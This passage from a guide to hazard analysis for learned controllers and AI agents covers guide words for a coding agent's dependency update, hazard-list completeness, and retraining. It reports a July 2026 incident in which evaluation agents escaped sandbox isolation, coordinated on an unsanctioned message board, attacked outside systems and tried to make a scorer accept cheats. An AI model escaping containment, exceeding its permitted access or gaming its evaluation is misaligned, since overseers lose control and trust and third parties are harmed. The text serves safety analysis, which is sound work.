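- Code and tests written by the agent become the standard for judging its later work.
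- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code and look for confirmation of what it claims.

The study shows that analysts can derive specific hazards from public documents, but not that any of these hazards is present at a real company. The researchers decline to rank the hazards without operating data. They also could not observe how people work, which FRAM normally relies on, and they expect that another team could produce a different list. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards.

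### Guide words for a dependency update

Updating a software dependency, a library that a program relies on, is a routine task for a coding agent. The team first writes down the intent:

*Change library A from version 2.3 to 2.4 in one repository. Edit only the files that must change for the program to work with it. Run the existing tests, submit the change for review, and stop if the user cancels.*

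The entries below are illustrative. The third column gives a legitimate reason for similar behaviour, because an agent often has to do things the user did not mention.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible innocent reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as | Agent also changes the rules for which tests run | Version 2.4 needs a new test setting | Compare the changed files with a permitted list |
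| Other than | Agent installs a different library with a similar name | The library's developers have renamed it | Offer two libraries with similar names |
| More | Agent's login can change every repository in the company | The program shares code with one other repository | List the login's permissions before the task starts |
| Late | Agent is still making changes after the user cancels | It is reversing a half-finished edit | Cancel at random moments and record what follows |
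| Less | Agent cannot download version 2.4 and looks for a way round the restriction | The company has a second approved source | Block the download and watch what the agent does |
| Part of | Agent changes the version number but not the code that uses the library | No other code needs to change | Run the whole program as well as the tests |

"More", meaning excessive access, is the easiest deviation to find because it exists before the agent does anything. An engineer can remove the excess access without predicting how the agent would use it. "As well as", meaning changes outside the task, takes more judgement. The team can list a few permitted changes in advance and require the agent to ask about any others.

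Before the team can call a stop late, it has to decide what stopping means. Ending the model's session may leave programs it started still running, while halting everything at once may leave a file half written. Carlucci and colleagues include both problems in their loss scenarios. For this task, a reasonable definition is that the agent starts no new command, ends any program it has started, and restores the last complete version of the code.

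"Less" can reveal hazards that are easy to overlook because restricting access seems safe. An agent that cannot complete its task by the expected route may try another, which is also one of the 35 types of loss scenario. The team should therefore test what the agent does when a restriction makes the task impossible. The correct response may be to report failure, which training that rewards only completed tasks would discourage.

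Since a team cannot fill in a worksheet for every possible request, it can keep permanent worksheets for the parts that many tasks share, such as the command line, the browser, the file editor and the stop control. The guide word "other than" still has to be applied to each request, because only the request specifies the right target. For tasks that could do serious damage, the team can have the user confirm a written statement of intent before the agent starts.

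### The July 2026 incident as a test of hindsight

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several models, running with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

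Three staff from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

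The Decoder initially described the agents' aim as stealing solutions to a test. Investigators later found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats, a form of reward hacking (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The evaluation had a fairly clear intent. Each agent was supposed to attack only its assigned target, from inside its own sandbox, and earn its score by solving the exercise. Simple guide words could have produced most of the deviations:

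| Attribute and guide word | Deviation a team could have written | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Target: other than | Agent attacks a system outside the exercise | Agents compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Access: more | Agent reaches the internet | Agents gained internet access |
| Communication: as well as | Agent also exchanges messages with other agents | About 1,200 agents used a message board |
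| Goal: other than | Agent works on deceiving the scorer | Agents tried to make it accept cheats |
| Intervention: late | Staff learn of an attack after it has begun | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face |

Earlier work had already described some of these deviations. Mylius lists an agent creating unauthorised communication channels as a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues' seventh hazard, published in June, covers an agent that influences its own evaluation. In their summary of public material, they also report that developers already recognised the risk of agents communicating with each other to bypass limits on individual instances.

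Coordination among hundreds of agents would have been harder to foresee. Carlucci and colleagues' control structure has one box for the agent, and Barrett and colleagues leave interactions among agents for later work. An analyst who studied one sandbox at a time might have written "agent sends a message" without considering what a thousand agents could achieve by sharing their results. To find that hazard, the team would need to add a box to the control structure for all the agents running at once.

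By June, a team had good reason to consider the individual deviations credible. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) graded incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions. Its examples included escaping from sandboxes and using security flaws to reach the internet. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged at OpenAI more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

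The whole event would probably have received a much lower rating. One of the investigators, who studies such behaviour for a living, called it "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and described being surprised by it, so an ordinary review team might well have dismissed a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents as far-fetched.

The team might also have trusted the isolation too much. A HAZOP worksheet would list "sandbox with no internet access" as a safeguard against "agent attacks an outside system", and the team could reasonably have gone on to the next row. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule of listing unsafe actions even when a safeguard should catch them, the team would have kept analyzing the hazard. The next step would have been to test the isolation against the models in the evaluation, with the same reduced safeguards.

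This exercise is too easy in hindsight. Applying eleven guide words to the five attributes in the table gives 55 prompts, and a team in June would not have known which five to worry about. In a fairer trial, analysts would list and rank the possible deviations in an evaluation before it took place, and someone else would then compare the list with what the agents did.

Better records would also improve such rankings. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment conditions led to the most serious ones. A team at OpenAI with a log of the behaviour that emerged in May could have entered the number of previous cases beside "agent reaches the internet" instead of guessing whether it was possible.

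## Judging completeness and repeating the analysis after retraining

A team that had worked through all 55 prompts for the July evaluation would have had a complete worksheet, and could still have missed the coordinated attack. When people call an analysis complete, they may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | For the delivery drone |
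|---|---|---|
| The team considered every prompt | A worksheet with no blank rows | All 385 combinations of guide word, attribute and node have an entry |
| The team found every hazard | Comparison with hazards that other teams, tests and accidents reveal | Years of flights expose no hazard missing from the list |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of frequency and severity, and a decision by people entitled to make it | The operator, the regulator and people living under the route accept the expected crash rate |

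A finished worksheet is evidence only that the team considered every prompt, and weak evidence if tired members wrote "not credible" in row after row. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend half-day sessions because teams get much less done in the afternoon after a morning of brainstorming. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a case study of process hazard analysis in the oil and gas industry, criticises a "check the box" mentality that persists even though accident investigators keep finding hazards that review teams missed.

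A team can't check directly whether it found every hazard, because nobody has the full list. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that people report over the system's lifetime. Such studies take years, so researchers more often compare methods or teams with each other. Lifetime studies are even harder for a learned controller, because developers may retrain it several times, leaving only a short record for each policy.

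### How far independent teams agree

Different teams often produce different hazard lists for the same system. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared HAZOPs of two industrial processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises earlier experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

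Teams can also disagree about how serious a hazard is, which affects whether the remaining risk looks acceptable. Caseley and colleagues studied two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Of 35 hazards that both contractors listed, they gave 23 the same severity. For two others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Some differences had good explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials.

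The National Academies treat good agreement between independent teams as an important sign that a set of requirements is valid. For a learned controller, agreement is better evidence if the teams have different backgrounds, because two teams of flight engineers might agree on every hazard in the forest and both overlook that the simulator had no footpaths.

### Guide words and unaided thinking

Software researchers ran two controlled experiments to test whether guide words help when analyzing use cases, which describe step by step how people use a system. Participants had an hour to list events that could interrupt each step, such as a customer paying with an expired card. Some used any method they liked, while the others combined the 11 standard guide words with three attributes: data passing in or out, stored data, and time.

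One experiment had 18 students and the other had 64 professionals. In both, participants with guide words found a significantly larger share of the events in the steps they reached, but they worked 1.7 to 2.5 times more slowly. The average share ranged from 15% for professionals without guide words to 26% for students with them. Even in the best group, participants therefore missed about three-quarters of the events on average, counting only events that at least one participant found.

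The improvement may disappear when time is short. Someone who finds 26% of the events but works at half speed will find fewer in an hour than someone who finds 15% at full speed. Thoroughness matters more than speed when the system is small enough for a team to cover completely. For a large system, it may be better to make a quick unaided pass and then apply guide words to the most dangerous parts.

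"No" led to about 48% of the valid events found with guide words, and "as well as" to less than 1%. Dropping "as well as" from every worksheet on this evidence would be a mistake, because it naturally leads analysts to consider whether a coding agent might change files outside its task. These experiments also tested individuals listing events in ordinary business software, not teams looking for hazards in a learned controller.

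### STPA compared with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment did not include HAZOP, and the researchers measured effectiveness by the number of different requirements identified, not the share of real hazards found.

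*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with HAZOP. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to driverless carriers that share a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Both groups took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios. The scenarios probably overlapped because the HAZOP guide words "early" and "late" prompt much the same questions as the timing category in STPA.

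That result is less favourable to STPA than its handbook's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found and much more. However, the comparison was qualitative, and the teams exchanged some ideas at the start while defining the system. Heikkilä and colleagues also found a difference that matters for learned controllers. HAZOP assumes that a system is safe when it does what its designers intended, so it gives little help with hazards in the intended behaviour, such as a drone taking a risky shortcut because its reward favours shortcuts.

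None of these researchers set out to examine a learned controller. Their results suggest that any single analysis of the drone would miss hazards, but they can't show which method would miss the fewest.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then counting how many of a later catch have tags. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to hazard lists. If two teams find $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards, with $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

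$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the drone and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 would still be unlisted. Even under ideal conditions, chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about ±10.

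The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same hazard. One contractor in the defence study listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. If a stricter reviewer found only 15 matches between the two drone lists, the estimated total would rise to 80, leaving 25 hazards unlisted. With 24 matches, the total would be 50, leaving 4 unlisted.

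In the defence study, independent safety auditors compared the contractors' lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards listed | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The final figures suggest that the contractors had missed only about one hazard between them. Caseley and colleagues think the lists had probably matured. But the estimated total also fell by about 20, and a different auditor did the matching the second time, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in judgement.

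The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Shared guide words break this assumption because they lead both teams to the same hazards. Suppose the drone has 80 hazards. The guide words point clearly to 40 of them, and each team finds 90% of those. They hardly suggest the other 40, and each team finds 10% of those. On average, the numbers are:

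| | Suggested by guide words | Hardly suggested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by each team | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by both teams | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |

The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49. The teams have listed about 47 different hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had missed 33. Both teams tend to miss the same hazards, so their lists overlap heavily and the analysis looks nearly finished.

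Using different methods reduces this problem but can make the estimate too high. If one team applies HAZOP to the sensors and another applies STPA to the company's management, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The two teams need to cover the same system and the same losses by different routes. Even then, the estimate is more useful as a warning that hazards are missing than as reassurance that the list is complete, so an estimate of zero missing hazards is a poor reason to stop.

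### Language models as assistants

Researchers have tried to automate HAZOP since the late 1980s, at first with programs that applied rules written by specialists. The results varied widely. According to Pasman and Rogers, reviewers judged only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one tool, HAZID, correct and useful, while another, PHASuite, roughly halved the time an analysis took. When they wrote, nobody had organised a trial of several tools on the same problems. *Automation for HAZOP Study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) reviewed work published between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the tools were still not fully automated and lacked a comprehensive knowledge base.

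Those results are weak evidence about current language models, which can work from an ordinary written description of a system. In the 2026 study of internal coding agents, the model's loss scenarios, about 250 in all, fell into 35 types, or about seven per type, so many were probably close variations. But such counts don't measure how many of the types were wrong, or how many the analysts would have missed without help.

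A useful trial would start with a list that people had made without the model, and then measure what the model added and how long the checking took. Suppose a team has listed 50 hazards for the drone and a model proposes 250 more entries. After review, the result might be:

| Reviewers' decision | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeats another of the model's entries | 150 |
| Impossible or irrelevant | 60 |
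| Already on the team's list | 30 |
| New and credible | 10 |

At three minutes per entry, the review takes 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes for each new hazard. That is a good use of time if one of the ten could kill somebody, but not if all ten are minor. The trial should also count valid entries that reviewers reject, since people who have just dismissed 200 entries may dismiss the next one too quickly.

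The team should finish its own list before reading the model's, so that the model does not influence which hazards people think of. It also should not treat the model as an independent team in a capture-recapture estimate. If the model has learned from published hazard analyses, it is likely to list the same familiar hazards as people do. If it has seen the team's list, the overlap between the two lists cannot be used to estimate how many hazards both missed.

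A model's suggestion belongs on the worksheet if someone can describe how it would lead to a loss and how to test it. This rule excludes vague entries such as "the policy behaves unexpectedly" without requiring reviewers to decide immediately how likely each hazard is.

### From hazard to evidence in AMLAS-RL

Listing a hazard achieves little unless it leads to a requirement and then a test. The AMLAS-RL process, which Imrie and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, links these through six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template for part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the evidence does not support a claim, they return to an earlier stage.

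In the worked example, a simulated wheeled vehicle carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle appear in random places, and the vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps. The developers set three safety requirements:

| Requirement | Reason | Term in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SR1: reach the destination before the energy runs out on at least 60% of missions | Knowledge of the task | Points for progress, but no term for energy |
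| SR2: spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | The HAZOP found substantial risk to the goods | Penalty of 0.1 per step |
| SR3: collide with the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions | Retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers staff | Penalty of 10 |

Comparing the requirements with the reward shows that the reward omits SR2's 20-step limit. It penalizes the 21st step in an unsafe zone no more than the first. The published formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would add 10 points for a collision. The trained vehicle collided fairly rarely, so the code probably has the correct sign, but a reviewer should check it.

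A separate verification team tested the finished policy without showing the developers its plan beforehand. It ran 500 missions with everything placed at random, and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour for probabilistic model checking.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random tests | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
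|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on each mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the random tests and would have gone on to deployment if those had been the only tests. In targeted tests that started it near the obstacle, it missed two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data management stage to reconsider the training and test plans.

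SR2 limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average, so the evidence for SR2 is weaker than it looks. If 80 missions spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and 20 missions spend 57, the average is 15.4, even though one mission in five far exceeds the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded it. The results for SR1 are too close to its limit to show whether the controller meets it. The random tests are compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 65%, and the tests near the obstacle with about 51% to 64%.

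The model-checking formulas also mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require collisions on at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, but errors like this can leave a requirement unsupported by its evidence without anyone noticing. A reviewer can find them by checking each requirement against its test.

The example shows how a team can connect hazards to evidence, but it does not test whether the HAZOP found the right hazards. Imrie and colleagues report only one of its findings, not the full worksheet. They suggest logging erroneous behaviour during deployment so that new hazards can be added to the analysis later. For instance, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could satisfy all three requirements and still damage the goods.

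### Why retraining reopens the analysis

Imrie and colleagues do not report retraining the vehicle, but retraining to reduce one hazard could increase another. If the developers added many more training missions that begin near the obstacle, the vehicle might learn to drive through unsafe zones to keep well away from it. This would reduce collisions but increase the risk to the goods.

The same thing could happen to the delivery drone. If a larger collision penalty, added to fix H-1, makes it fly through the forest at 4 m/s instead of 8 m/s, it will need only 0.8 m to stop instead of 3.2 m. But 300 m of forest will take 75 seconds instead of about 38, so the drone will be more likely to run out of battery before it reaches the customer (H-2).

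Retraining can change the controller's behaviour even if the developers change nothing. Training usually begins with random parameters, and the simulator generates random trees and gusts. With different random numbers, the same code and reward can produce a policy that earns the same average score but passes trees on the other side. A later policy from the same training run can also fail tests that an earlier one passed, as happened in the DreamTest parking trials.

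Comparing overall failure rates can hide new failures introduced by retraining. Suppose the old drone policy fails 50 of 1,000 saved tests and the new one fails 30. If only 10 of those 30 failures are among the original 50, the new policy fails 20 tests that the old one passed, even though its overall failure rate is lower. The team needs to examine those 20 before release, especially if any involve people.

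Retraining is also routine for some systems. For controllers that meet new kinds of objects in service, the National Academies recommend an "outer loop" in which developers detect the new objects, collect data on them and retrain the controller. Each retraining produces a policy that nobody has yet analysed for hazards.

### What to keep, retest and redo

Repeating the whole analysis after every training run would be wasteful, because much of it concerns the drone and its surroundings. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends an impact analysis of each change and automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests against their original pass criteria. For a learned controller, a team could divide the work as follows:

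| Part of the analysis | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and safety limits | Keep, unless the drone's use or surroundings have changed | They do not depend on the policy |
| Guide-word prompts and suggested deviations | Keep, and add any new ones | They are questions to ask of any policy |
| Decisions that a deviation is harmless | Retest | The old policy may have handled it well and the new one badly |
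| Saved tests, both passed and failed | Retest | The new policy may fail tests that the old one passed |
| Reward analysis | Keep if the reward and training conditions are unchanged; otherwise redo | A new term can create a new loophole |
| Automated searches for failures | Redo | The old searches followed the old policy's weaknesses |
| Estimates of the failure rate | Redo with a fresh random sample | The old sample measured a different policy |
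| Names given to features inside the network | Redo | The same feature may be absent or have a different role |
| Runtime filter | Keep the calculation; retest it with the new policy | The policy may bring the drone to the filter's limits more often |

The order of the work matters too:

1. Record the exact version of the policy, code, reward, simulator and random seeds, so that everyone knows which policy the evidence describes.
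2. List every intended change and ask which hazards it could affect, including hazards that it was not meant to address.
3. Run the saved tests on both policies and compare the results test by test.
4. Search for new failures, starting with conditions that the new training emphasised and conditions that it made rarer.
5. Have a separate team write new tests that the developers have not seen.
6. Update the hazard list and the safety case, then decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

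New tests are necessary because developers learn from old ones. After the vehicle failed near the obstacle, its developers knew to train for starts 0.2 to 0.3 m away from it. Passing the same test after retraining would show that they had fixed that case, but would reveal less about other weaknesses. The verification team should keep the old test in the regression set and add new ones, such as starts between two unsafe zones.

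Some events should reopen the analysis even without retraining. Pasman and Rogers note that plants tend to repeat their HAZOPs about every five years because equipment and operations change, and recommend learning from near misses in between. A drone company that starts delivering at night has changed the operating envelope, even if the policy is the same. If the policy continues to learn in service, there is no single moment of retraining, so the company has to limit how far the policy's behaviour can change before stopping to test it again.

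### What the standards ask for

Functional safety standards cover systems that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as emergency brakes. The general standard, IEC 61508, requires hazard and risk analysis, safety requirements, validation, and an impact analysis when engineers modify the system. It was written for conventional engineering, and the IET warns that the usual methods for building AI differ greatly from those the established standards recommend. Developers therefore have to justify the safety of AI systems with other arguments.

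ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, describes three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet. Each has a counterpart in the methods above:

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| AI performs a safety function | The drone's policy is solely responsible for avoiding people |
| A conventional safety function protects against an AI controller | A runtime filter corrects the policy's commands |
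| AI helps to design or develop a safety function | A language model suggests hazards for the filter to prevent |

IET recommends using the report's framework to assess how directly an application affects safety and how far developers can justify the technology using established safety principles. When IET wrote, PAS 8800, a separate specification for road vehicles, was close to its final draft. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was to turn the technical report into preliminary requirements, was due in 2026. A team should check the status of both before relying on either.

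UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, instead calls for a safety case. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions and testing. This suits learned controllers because no conventional design specification is needed. But a team can fill in a safety-case template as mechanically as a worksheet, and a claim such as "all hazards have been identified" remains doubtful even when the supporting evidence is neatly organized.

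The National Academies also conclude that machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, partly because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. Following a process does not remove that problem. The drone's developers could document every stage perfectly and still have a policy that crashes into a kind of branch that was rare in training.

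### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who was not involved in the analysis can find many weaknesses without repeating it. These are worth looking for first:

| Sign of weakness | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| Deviations have no stated reference | What should the controller have done, and according to whom? |
| The list has not changed since testing began | Did the tests really reveal nothing new? |
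| Many rows end with "safeguard in place" | Who has tested that safeguard against this controller? |
| Every hazard involves a broken component | How could the controller cause harm when everything works? |
| The tests report only averages | How often did a single run break the limit? |
| A requirement has no matching test | What result would show that the controller had failed it? |
| The developers wrote all the tests | Which conditions would an outsider have chosen? |
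| A second team found almost the same hazards | Did it use the same guide words or see the first team's list? |
| The evidence describes an earlier policy | Which tests has the current policy passed? |
| Nobody outside the company helped to set the acceptable risk | Who bears the danger, and did anyone ask them? |

A reviewer with only an hour should trace one serious hazard from the worksheet through the requirement, the reward and the test to the current policy's result. In the wheeled-vehicle example, tracing SR2 would reveal that the reward omits the 20-step limit and that the test uses an average.
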